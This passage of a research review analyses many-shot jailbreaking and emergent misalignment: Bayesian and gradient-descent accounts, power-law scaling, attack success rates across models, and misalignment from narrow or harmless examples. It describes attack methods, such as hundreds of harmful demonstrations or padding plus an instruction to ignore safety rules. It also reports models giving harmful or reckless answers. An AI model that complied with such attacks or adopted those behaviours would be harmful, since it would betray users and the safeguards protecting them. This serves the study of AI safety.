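Arora and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning merely changes the prior over tasks and leaves the model's knowledge of them intact. Their fitted values for the other parameters do not fully support this:

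| Test | $K$ before tuning | $K$ after tuning | $P^+$ before tuning | $P^+$ after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

The ranges cover answers for and against each trait. On harmful requests, tuning cut the ceiling by more than half and more than doubled the efficiency. On the questionnaires, it raised the ceiling and cut the efficiency by more than half.

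These values are hard to interpret individually because $P^-$ is not directly observable, and a smaller gap between $P^+$ and $P^-$ can have much the same effect on the posterior as a lower $K$. The untuned model also performed worse in long prompts, which may have distorted its fits. The comparison shows that one 8-billion-parameter model could still learn unsafe behaviour from examples after tuning, but not that tuning changed only the prior.

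### Reading examples as temporary training

On the rival account, reading $N$ demonstrations affects a model's output much as training on them by gradient descent would, except that the effect lasts only while the demonstrations are in the prompt. Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error, then moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it.

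The best evidence comes from small models trained on thousands of problems in linear regression, the task of fitting a straight-line relationship. Each problem is laid out as examples followed by a question. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) reviews findings that transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, learn to carry out gradient descent on the examples in their prompts. Ordinary language models are trained to predict the next word of varied text, so they may learn a different method.

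Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, derive a result that applies more widely. In a transformer, an attention layer combines information from the prompt and passes its output to a second network, whose first operation is to multiply that output by a table of weights $W$. Let $a$ be the attention output for the request alone, and $a_C$ the output when demonstrations precede it. The demonstrations then have the same effect as removing them and adding this to $W$:

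$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}$$

The symbol $\top$ turns a column of numbers into a row. For example, if $W = (1, 2)$ and the attention output is $(1, 0)$ without the demonstrations and $(1, 1)$ with them, the original weights give 1 without the demonstrations and 3 with them. The formula adds $(2, 0)$ to the weights, and the new weights, $(3, 2)$, give 3 without the demonstrations.

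This equivalence is exact, but it holds for any prompt, including one with no examples, and even for an untrained network. Dherin and colleagues write the successive changes as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form follows from the algebra, since any sequence of additions to a set of weights can be written this way. They show that the steps reduce a meaningful prediction error only for a simplified kind of attention with specially chosen weights. The change in $W$ also depends on the request, whereas ordinary training produces one set of weights for all requests. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula to more realistic transformers but leaves models trained on language to future work.

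### A measured drift and a disputed proof

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, apply this account to harmful demonstrations. They placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and recorded the activations, or internal signals, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the request's last token. They plotted the activations in two dimensions chosen to capture the main variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts.

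As the number of demonstrations increased from one to 16, the request's activations moved progressively from among those of harmful prompts to the harmless side. Chen and colleagues describe this movement as nearly linear and infer that each demonstration adds a small, consistent shift.

The drift is informative because it occurs inside the model while the request stays the same. But the mixture account also predicts a gradual drift, since each demonstration makes compliance more likely. The plot contains only harmful demonstrations, so it cannot separate the effect of their content from the effect of a longer prompt. A comparison with harmless demonstrations of the same length would help separate the two.

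Chen and colleagues go further and state that reading the demonstrations is equivalent to fine-tuning on them. Their argument writes the activation after reading $N$ demonstrations as

$$Z^*(x) = Z(x;\,\theta - \eta\,\bar g) \approx Z(x;\theta) - \eta\,J\,\bar g, \qquad \bar g = \frac{g_1 + \dots + g_N}{N}$$

Here $Z(x;\theta)$ is the activation for request $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$, $g_i$ is the gradient of the model's error on harmful demonstration $i$, $J$ gives the rate at which the activation changes with each weight, and $\eta$ is the step size. The right-hand side is a first-order approximation, which ignores effects that are negligible when the step is small.

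The argument does not prove the equivalence, because the first expression assumes it by defining the activation after reading the demonstrations as the activation after a step of gradient descent. The expansion correctly gives the direction in which such a step would move the activation, but does not show whether reading demonstrations produces that step. The formula of Dherin and colleagues, which Chen and colleagues also use, cannot show this either, because it holds for every prompt.

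The equation also fits the drift poorly because it averages the gradients instead of adding them. Sixteen similar demonstrations would move the activation about as far as one, unless $\eta$ grew with the number of demonstrations. A sum would grow, but that would make the small-step approximation less reliable for longer attacks.

A direct test would train a copy of the model on the same demonstrations and compare the effect with that of putting them in the prompt. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, made this comparison using harmless tasks on LLaMA-7B, a model trained on ordinary text. They found that demonstrations and gradient descent changed the model's output probabilities in different ways. The order of demonstrations in a prompt matters, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch of examples ignores order because it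 averages their gradients. Training on one example at a time does depend on order, but in a test with ten orderings of eight news-classification examples, its sensitivity to order differed from that of in-context learning.

They add that earlier theoretical constructions require more than 99.99% of the weights in some tables to be zero, a far higher share than in real models. They conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

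### Where models depart from Bayes' rule

Sensitivity to order is a problem for the mixture account as well, because a Bayesian learner that treats examples as independent ignores their order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested a related requirement, the martingale property. Suppose a learner starts with no view about a coin's bias and sees 50 flips, 15 of them heads. It should give the next flip a 31% chance of heads. If it first simulates 25 more flips and then predicts again, its predictions should still average 31% over many repetitions, because simulated flips contain no new information.

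Falck and colleagues ran such tests with Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models, using coin flips, numbers from a bell curve, and short patient records listing a symptom and a disease. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 further results, although GPT-4 often failed. Violations were more common with 100. On the bell-curve data in the main comparison, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only models tested on the patient records, also departed from the Bayesian answer there.

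Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in the language models they tested is not Bayesian. Their tests used models from 2024 or earlier and small artificial datasets, and did not cover harmful demonstrations. A model could fail these tests and still approximately follow the Bayesian curve when researchers average over many prompts, as Arora and colleagues did. Arora and colleagues do not claim to have proved that language models are Bayesian, because other curves fit equally well.

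Later results are mixed. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that, across five families of models without instruction tuning, larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes' rule. *Position* (2026), which argues for building Bayesian methods into systems of AI agents, cites work in which models departed systematically from Bayes' rule when researchers manipulated the user's stated preferences. *Position* suggests that models may behave in a Bayesian way only in some settings.

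*From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) showed that how well a model updates on evidence can also depend on whether it reasons before answering. In one test, models had to identify an invented protein from eight possibilities by choosing among six experiments. The prompt supplied the prior and all the probabilities needed for Bayes' rule. Without reasoning, all five open-weight models updated poorly. By the end, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an ideal Bayesian that chose its own experiments.

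The three models with a reasoning mode came close to the exact posterior when they used it. Gemma-4-31B matched the ideal learner throughout. In a harder version of the task with no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well once it could write and run code.

These reasoning models explicitly applied Bayes' rule to priors and likelihoods given in the prompt. A prompt containing harmful demonstrations does not supply these, so success at the protein task does not show that a model weighs such demonstrations in a Bayesian way.

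The mixture and temporary-training accounts may also overlap. According to *Context Collapse*, transformers trained on linear regression can imitate both gradient descent and ridge regression, a method that pulls estimates towards zero. Ridge regression gives exactly the Bayesian average when the errors are normally distributed and the prior is normal and centred on zero. On such problems, a network could reach the Bayesian answer by a process that resembles training.

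## How the number of demonstrations changes a model's behaviour

More demonstrations should make the demonstrated behaviour more likely, whether a model treats them as evidence or as a kind of temporary training. Wei and colleagues measured this in a paper first released in 2023, placing up to 20 harmful demonstrations before each request. The models they tested had short context windows, which still limited the attack. The table gives the success rates from a later version of the paper on HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests from 2024 that includes a classifier to judge the responses.

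| Harmful demonstrations | Vicuna 7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 7B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| 1 | 24% | 19% | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 59% | 38% | 43% | 12% |
| 10 | 60% | 50% | 46% | 32% |
| 15 | 62% | n/a | 53% | 55% |
| 20 | n/a | n/a | n/a | 65% |

The missing values are for prompts too long for the model's context window. The three small models changed most within the first five demonstrations, whereas GPT-4 barely changed until it had ten. On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the models refused almost every request without demonstrations, and their compliance rose more steeply as demonstrations were added. Vicuna's compliance rose from 1% to 89% with 15 demonstrations.

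### From five demonstrations to 256

By 2024, context windows were long enough for Anil and colleagues to use hundreds of demonstrations. They tried to get models, mainly Claude 2.0, to answer malicious requests, such as for help with weapons or disinformation; to answer yes-or-no questions as someone with a malign personality would, with psychopathy as the main example; and to insult users who had asked innocent questions.

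The attack never worked with five demonstrations but worked consistently with 256. On malicious requests, the share of harmful answers was still rising at the longest prompts, of nearly 70,000 tokens. On the personality questions and the insults, Claude 2.0 adopted the demonstrated behaviour almost completely. The researchers also used Claude 2.0 to judge the answers to malicious requests, prompting it with about a dozen labelled examples. Its labels matched human ones on about 98% of 2,000 test responses.

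They also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B on the personality questions. About 128 demonstrations were enough for all the models to adopt the harmful behaviour. That number applies to short questions with one-word answers, and a model may need more or fewer demonstrations before it writes dangerous instructions.

Some members of the team repeated the main experiment on HarmBench with separately written code. On Claude 2.0, many-shot jailbreaking succeeded more often than any other attack in that benchmark, sometimes by a wide margin.

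### The power law

Anil and colleagues found that the negative log-likelihood of a harmful answer falls along a regular curve as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows:

$$\text{NLL}(n) = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

The intercept $C$ sets how unlikely the answer is at the start. The researchers describe it as measuring the model's behaviour without demonstrations, but the formula has no finite value at $n = 0$. The negative log-likelihood after one demonstration is $C + K$.

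The exponent $\alpha$ sets how quickly the first term shrinks as the number of demonstrations $n$ grows. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies the term by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is a 29% reduction when $\alpha = 0.5$. Going from one demonstration to two therefore shrinks the term by the same proportion as going from 100 to 200.

The constant $K$ is a floor. However many demonstrations the prompt contains, the negative log-likelihood cannot fall below it. If $K$ is zero, the curve becomes a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, with a slope of $-\alpha$:

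$$\log \text{NLL}(n) = \log C - \alpha \log n$$

The number of demonstrations needed to bring the negative log-likelihood down to a threshold $T$ is

$$n = \left(\frac{C}{T - K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

provided that $T$ is above $K$. Take a threshold of 1, which corresponds to a probability of about 37% for the harmful answer. The values below are invented to show what each term does.

| $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Demonstrations needed |
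|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 256 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 64 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | No number is enough |

Doubling $C$ quadruples the number of demonstrations the attacker needs, while halving $\alpha$ multiplies it by 16. Doubling $C$ has a larger effect when $\alpha$ is smaller. With $\alpha$ at 0.25, it would raise the number from 256 to 4,096. A defence that only raises $C$ can therefore protect a model with a short context window, but a longer window may undo the protection. The safety training that Anil and colleagues tested mostly raised $C$ and left $\alpha$ nearly unchanged.

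A negative log-likelihood threshold of 1 makes sense for a yes-or-no question. For long answers, it adds up over every token of the prepared text, and for the insults it was on the order of 100. It can stay that high even when the model is very likely to produce a different insult, so researchers still have to sample responses to find out when the model starts to comply.

Ackerman and Panickssery found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They point out that researchers can use such a curve to estimate the effect of more demonstrations than a model's context window can hold. These estimates are less reliable than the fit itself, because Arora and colleagues showed that several other curves fit such data about as well. Curves that agree over the measured range can diverge beyond it.

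Success rates need a different curve because they cannot go below zero or above 100%. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* uses an S-shaped curve for attacks that combine text and images. Its inputs are the number of harmful demonstrations, their share of all demonstrations, the number of harmful categories they cover and the strength of the adversarial input. The researchers fitted the curve to some of their measurements, and it accurately predicted the success rate for combinations they had held back. This is a stricter test than checking the fit on the same data, but it covers new combinations of the same factors, not necessarily much longer prompts.

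### Harmless tasks and larger models

Power laws also describe how models learn harmless tasks from their prompts. Anil and colleagues found them on six public tests that included trivia, common-sense questions and logic puzzles. They take this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, developers may find it hard to block the attack without making models worse at learning from legitimate examples.

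However, the shape of a curve is weak evidence about its cause. In the same paper, the researchers analyse a simplified mathematical model of a transformer and describe two mechanisms in it that each produce power laws. Harmful and harmless tasks could therefore follow similar curves for different reasons. The result also leaves open whether training could reduce $\alpha$ for harmful behaviour alone.

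The team then compared models of five sizes from the Claude 2.0 family. Larger models generally needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of a harmful answer, and their exponents were larger. All five had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards good responses, so the comparison is fairer than one between different companies' models. The results suggest that larger models learn better from examples, and that attackers benefit from this too.

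It does not follow that a larger model is always easier to attack. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, tested two other families with 512 harmful demonstrations and an ordinary instruction to be a helpful chatbot:

| Family | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters) | 92% | 22% | 4% |
| Llama 3 (3, 8 and 70 billion parameters) | 0% | 0% | 78% |

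Success fell as model size increased in the Qwen family but rose in the Llama family. The Llama row mixes versions 3.1 and 3.2, so those models differ in more than size. Differences in safety training or in how models handle long prompts could easily outweigh any general effect of size.

### More demonstrations or just a longer prompt?

Adding demonstrations also makes the prompt longer, so an apparent effect of number could be an effect of length. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues built three sets of demonstrations that each filled a window of about 128,000 tokens, one with 128 long demonstrations, one with 512 medium ones and one with 2,048 short ones. They tested 50 requests that models had refused when asked directly. In this and most of their other experiments, they also started the prompt with an instruction telling the model to ignore its safety rules.

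The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-70B, with the number of demonstrations in brackets.

| Approximate prompt length (tokens) | Long demonstrations | Medium demonstrations | Short demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 6.0% (8) | 2.0% (32) | 68.0% (128) |
| 32,000 | 2.0% (32) | 4.2% (128) | 22.5% (512) |
| 64,000 | 3.0% (64) | 4.0% (256) | 30.7% (1,024) |
| 128,000 | 88.3% (128) | 84.8% (512) | 80.0% (2,048) |

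At full context length, the attack did no better with 2,048 demonstrations than with 128. Kim and colleagues conclude that context length is the main factor and that the number of demonstrations matters much less. The last row supports this conclusion, but the first does not, because at about 8,000 tokens the success rate ranged from 2% to 68% depending on which demonstrations filled the prompt.

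With long demonstrations, success was still 3% when the context window was half full, but jumped to 88% when it was full. This looks more like a failure near the window's limit than a gradual effect of length. When the ordinary instruction replaced the hostile one, success on all six models was close to zero at most prompt lengths, and large increases came only with the longest prompts.

Kim and colleagues also replaced the harmful demonstrations with harmless questions and answers, essays or meaningless filler text. On the Llama models, these often worked at least as well as the harmful demonstrations. A model can't learn to give harmful answers from filler text, so some other process must be weakening its refusals. The hostile instruction was still in the prompt, so these experiments show that irrelevant text can help such an instruction succeed, but not that irrelevant text alone would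 make a model comply.

Before instruction tuning, Llama-3.1-8B behaved as the theory of in-context learning predicts, with harmful demonstrations making harmful answers more likely and harmless ones having little effect. After tuning, it resisted harmful demonstrations better but was more vulnerable to harmless ones. Tuning may have taught the model to recognise a series of harmful exchanges without making its refusals reliable in long prompts generally.

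Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested the effect of context length without demonstrations or a hostile instruction. They asked AI agents to carry out harmful tasks with software tools and added random padding of up to 200,000 tokens. GPT-5 kept refusing at a very high rate. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% as the padding grew. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80%, but the paper is inconsistent about the final rate, giving about 10% in one place and half the original rate in another.

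Grok 4 Fast refused less often at 200,000 tokens but was no more dangerous in this test, because it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. Context length alone can therefore raise or lower a model's refusal rate, and it may also damage the model's abilities.

### How far the two findings conflict

Anil and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues partly because they measured different things. Kim and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B the negative log-likelihood of harmful answers fell steadily with more demonstrations while the success rate stayed near zero. A model can therefore assign harmful answers a higher probability and still refuse. They add that negative log-likelihood tends to fall in longer prompts regardless of content, so some of the decline may be unrelated to harmful behaviour.

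Their own success rates may count some answers that contain nothing useful to an attacker, because they told the judge, GPT-4o, that a response accepting a request was probably harmful.

Prompt length cannot explain everything that Anil and colleagues observed. A long prompt might weaken a model's refusals, but its length does not explain why a model would insult someone who has asked an innocent question, as Claude 2.0 did after demonstrations of exactly that behaviour. The personality experiments also used short questions, so many demonstrations fit in a small context window. Anil and colleagues also found that demonstrations on a single unrelated topic could fail where more varied ones succeeded.

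Unlike Anil and colleagues, Kim and colleagues saw no consistent advantage from varied demonstrations. They suggest that the source of the demonstrations may explain the difference. They took theirs from public datasets, whereas Anil and colleagues generated new ones, which may have been less familiar to the models. Meta had also trained Llama 3.1 to resist many-shot attacks.

The two teams may well have observed different effects that can occur in the same prompt. Demonstrations teach a model a pattern, and very long prompts make some models' refusals unreliable. To measure each effect separately, researchers would need to compare harmful and harmless demonstrations of equal length on the same model, without a hostile instruction.

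### How newer models fare

In 2026, Chen and colleagues reported that attacks with 32 harmful demonstrations succeeded about 10% of the time against GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 became more vulnerable as the number of demonstrations grew, but with 256 the success rates were only 10.7% and 12.1%. These rates are far below the 81% that Wei and colleagues measured on AdvBench for a 2023 version of GPT-4, which suggests that developers have made the attack harder.

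Results from November 2026 show that this progress is uneven. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) presents a different attack and compares it with many-shot jailbreaking using 256 demonstrations, among other methods. The rates below average the results on 50 AdvBench requests and 80 HarmBench requests.

| Model | Success rate with 256 demonstrations |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% |
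| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 2.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable model here, comes from Anthropic, which took part in the original research on the attack. The judges largely agreed on its rate, with results from 64% to 71%. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rates ranged from 36% on HarmBench to 54% on AdvBench. The low rates are less conclusive than the high ones, because another set of demonstrations might succeed even where this set scored zero. The main comparison also has no results for the requests without demonstrations, so it cannot show how much of the 44% or 68.5% the demonstrations caused.

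Comparing rates between papers is riskier still. Three of the studies tested some of the same models, with very different results:

| Model | Study | Demonstrations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Kim and colleagues | 64 | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chen and colleagues | 64 | 63.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Kim and colleagues | 256 | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | *For Research Purpose Only* | 256 | 28% |
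| Qwen2.5-7B | Chen and colleagues | 256 | 39.5% |
| GPT-4o | Chen and colleagues | 32 | About 10% |
| GPT-4o | *For Research Purpose Only* | 256 | 0% |

The figures from Kim and colleagues are for the ordinary instruction. Chen and colleagues report the Llama and Qwen rates as results for 32 demonstrations in their main table, but for 64 and 256 in their text.

The studies used different requests, demonstrations and judges, and any of these could produce gaps of this size. *JailMeter* (2026) applied eight published ways of judging attacks to the same responses and found large differences. One method caught nearly 99% of the real successes, but only 29% of the responses it counted as successes were real.

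Comparisons within one study are more reliable than comparisons across studies because the same judge scores every model. Within-study comparisons show that models available in 2026 differ greatly in how well they resist hundreds of harmful demonstrations.

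## How far a model generalises from narrow examples

An attacker who wants instructions they don't know can't write them out as demonstrations, but they can show the model harmful answers on other subjects and hope that it generalises. Anil and colleagues tested whether this works. The attack depends on the model picking up a broad tendency to answer harmful requests, rather than a habit limited to the topics in its prompt.

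### Demonstrations on the wrong topic

The requests fell into four categories: violence and hate, deception, discrimination, and illegal or regulated goods. After 205 demonstrations of deception, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to 73% of further requests about deception. Demonstrations from the other three categories combined worked about as well, but demonstrations of discrimination alone failed.

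The researchers then made each category the target in turn, taking demonstrations only from the other three. In most cases the attack was weaker than with demonstrations on the target topic, but it still improved steadily as they added more demonstrations. On HarmBench, demonstrations from the target's own category helped, mainly when there were few of them, but the attack also worked without them.

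The evidence that narrow demonstrations fail is weaker than the evidence that varied ones succeed, because the detailed results cover only one narrow case, in which the demonstrations were about discrimination and the test questions were about deception. Answers in these two categories may also differ in form. In the samples that Anil and colleagues print, the discriminatory answer is an argument in prose, while the answers in the other categories are numbered steps. A model that had learned only the form of the demonstrated answers might therefore have done badly on deception too.

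### Why variety could matter

Research on human reasoning suggests another explanation. In *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, Hayes, Navarro and colleagues (2019) imagine someone who learns that dogs and wolves produce a substance called leptine and wonders which other animals do. Under strong sampling, the pair points to canines for the same reason that 2, 2, 2 pointed to "only the number 2". With 36 species of canine and 5,000 of mammal, the pair is nearly 20,000 times more likely if only canines produce leptine than if all mammals do. If the examples are a dog and a koala, only "all mammals" fits, whatever the learner assumes about sampling. Variety should therefore matter most to a learner who assumes strong sampling.

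Hayes and colleagues showed 184 adults three living things with some property and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely it was that a whole category shared it. The average rating was 5.08 for varied examples and 4.48 for similar ones. The gap was larger among people who believed that someone had deliberately chosen the examples than among those who believed the examples came from random pages of a book. However, about 30% of the people who believed the choice was deliberate showed little or no effect of variety.

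The same reasoning can be applied to Claude 2.0, although Anil and colleagues do not offer this interpretation. Suppose the four categories are equally common, and a learner compares the rule "answer harmful requests about discrimination" with the rule "answer all harmful requests". With strong sampling, each demonstration of discrimination is four times as likely under the narrow rule, so five of them favour that rule by 1,024 to one, but a single demonstration from another category rules it out.

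This account works only if the learner gives almost no prior probability to odd rules such as "answer all harmful requests except those about deception". When every demonstration comes from the other three categories, each is 4/3 times as likely under that rule as under "answer all harmful requests", so 205 demonstrations favour the odd rule by more than $10^{25}$ to one. Without a very low prior to outweigh this evidence, the learner would have adopted the odd rule and the attack would have failed, but it succeeded. Hayes and colleagues make a similar assumption when they exclude combinations of categories from their example.

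Direct evidence that language models reason this way is limited. *Inductive reasoning in humans and large language models* (2023) reports that GPT-4 only partly showed the effect of variety, and that the study's human participants did not show it at all.

### Bad advice that spreads

In other experiments, models that learned one kind of bad behaviour from narrow examples also behaved badly on unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this by fine-tuning a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48.

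The effect can also occur without training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight demonstrations of an assistant giving reckless advice, either about money or about extreme sports, and then asked it one of 64 mostly unrelated questions. They repeated this with ten separate sets of demonstrations for each topic. Another model judged the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

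Gemini gave misaligned answers 30.6% of the time after the financial demonstrations and 32.3% after the sporting ones. When someone asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, for example, it recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. The rates were almost as high (28.6% and 31.4%) on the 35 of the 64 questions that had no connection to money or physical risk. People who rated a sample of answers without knowing which prompts had produced them found similar rates.

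Most other models gave misaligned answers less often. After the financial demonstrations, Grok 4.1 gave them 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 1.6%. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none, but with only 32 answers per condition, their true rates could still be several per cent. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent effect, even with 128 demonstrations.

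These results do not directly contradict the failure of narrow demonstrations on Claude 2.0. Anil and colleagues needed the model to answer requests it normally refuses, whereas Liu and colleagues mostly asked harmless questions. The models also come from different companies and are more than two years apart.

Gemini's behaviour is nevertheless hard to explain by strong sampling. If a tenth of all questions concern money, eight financial demonstrations favour "give reckless advice about money" over "give reckless advice about everything" by 100 million to one. The broad rule can remain plausible if the learner treats the questions as given and learns only from the answers, as in the mixture model of Wei and colleagues. The effect was strongest with two to eight demonstrations and weakened in longer prompts, as strong sampling would predict when examples on one topic accumulate. But Liu and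 colleagues found that refusals also rose in the longer prompts, which could explain the decline.

### Persona, request or surface pattern

A model could give bad answers on new topics because it infers what sort of character is speaking, infers that the user wants more of the same, or copies the form of the text. Liu and colleagues tried to separate some of these explanations by presenting the same eight financial answers to Gemini in different ways.

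| Presentation of the eight answers | Misaligned answers to new questions |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Excerpts from documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that style | 52.3% |
| Excerpts from documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

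Simple copying of the layout does not explain these results. The labelled questions and answers had much the same layout as the demonstrations but almost no effect. The instruction to continue had a large effect with harmful text, but the rate stayed at zero when the documents contained sound advice.

That pattern suggests that the model infers what the user wants, and earlier work by Afonin and colleagues points the same way. According to Liu and colleagues, that work attributes the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and shows that instructions to prioritise the context strengthen it. But Grok 4.1's response to the instruction to continue also depended on where the financial advice appeared. It gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time when the advice appeared as its own earlier replies, and 1.0% when the same advice appeared as output from a software tool. Gemini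 followed the instruction in both cases.

A written description of a misaligned character, without any examples, raised Gemini's rate to 68.8% in the financial version of the test. A persona is therefore enough to produce the behaviour, but this does not show that demonstrations work by evoking one. Asking a model to play a character is also a request, so such an experiment cannot cleanly separate the effect of the persona from compliance with the request.

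Fine-tuning studies provide more direct evidence for personas because researchers can intervene inside the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified a small set of directions in the activations of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that represented personas before any harmful training. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the model without fine-tuning it produced misalignment rates of up to 45.4%. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features to web pages with stories about villains and domination.

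Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea of a general evil persona. They compared the original model's internal representation of each test question with the average representation of the harmful training questions. The further a question was from that average, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Changing only the format, by rewriting medical advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%.

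If a persona had taken over the whole model, it should not weaken in this way as questions become less like the training data. A persona could still play a part if questions that resemble the training data evoke it more strongly, so the two sets of findings are compatible.

Li and colleagues also prompted four models with eight demonstrations of malicious answers and found no tendency for harm to decrease with distance. They conclude that fine-tuning and prompting work differently. However, they appear to have measured distance from the insecure code, which was unrelated to the eight demonstrations. The test therefore doesn't show whether misbehaviour learned from a prompt fades with distance from the examples in that prompt.

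How far a behaviour spreads also depends on the behaviour. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or flattering answers and compared how often the behaviour appeared in the training domain and elsewhere. The two rates approximately followed

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{elsewhere}}) \approx \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}})$$

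where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve (50% becomes 0, and 16% becomes about −1). The intercept $\alpha$ and slope $\beta$ depended on the pair of domains but were similar across models. Flattery appeared about as often in new domains as in the trained one. Unsafe advice spread less completely and was harder to predict. For models left out of the fit, the line explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe answers, compared with 94% for flattery.

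### Harmless examples with a harmful result

In all these experiments, a reader could see that something was wrong with the examples. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, instead used examples that were appropriate in their own context. They fine-tuned four small open models on about 1,000 question-and-answer pairs at a time, after using a language model to screen out misaligned pairs. They then tested the models in a setting where the same behaviour would be wrong.

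| Training examples | Test questions | Misaligned before | Misaligned after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting farm animals by sex | Equal treatment of men and women | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy of people's data | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Factual accounts of risky acts, such as animals leaping from cliffs | Physical safety of people | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

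The ranges cover the four models. The harm was mostly confined to the matching test. No fine-tuned model exceeded 2% on a standard set of emergent misalignment questions, so a developer who ran only general safety tests would probably have missed the problem.

Bakman and colleagues found that the models represented the training and test questions similarly, so fine-tuning changed how they handled both. Reducing this similarity during training lowered misalignment in most cases. Shared wording contributed but was not essential, since heavily reworded questions still drew far more misaligned answers than before fine-tuning. A persona explains these results poorly, because the internal directions linked to misalignment in the three domains had almost nothing in common.

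The team had built these datasets to produce the effect. To test whether it could arise by accident, they took Dolly, a widely used training set, and picked 391 examples that involve choosing among options, such as which vehicle to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. Training on these examples increased unfair answers about groups of people more than training on 391 random Dolly examples did.

Harmless items could also combine to suggest a harmful persona. Suppose a training set consists of biographical details that each fit many people but together fit one notorious person. If a learner initially gives that person a probability of one in a million, and each detail is twice as likely under that identity as otherwise, 20 independent details raise the probability to 51% and 30 raise it to 99.9%. The learner could therefore identify the person from harmless facts. This doesn't show that a language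 model would then adopt the person's conduct, and the experiments on context confusion don't address that question because they involve no persona.

### What item-by-item filters miss

Filtering examples one at a time can work when the individual examples are harmful. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) scored harmful training examples by their estimated contribution to emergent misalignment. Filtering by these scores substantially reduced the misalignment. A simpler score, based on how harmful each example looked, also identified influential examples.

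A filter that checks examples one at a time cannot detect a persona that emerges only when the details are combined, because each detail would pass on its own. Checking combinations is soon impractical, since 1,000 examples contain 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. A reviewer who read the whole set at once might recognise the person the details describe.

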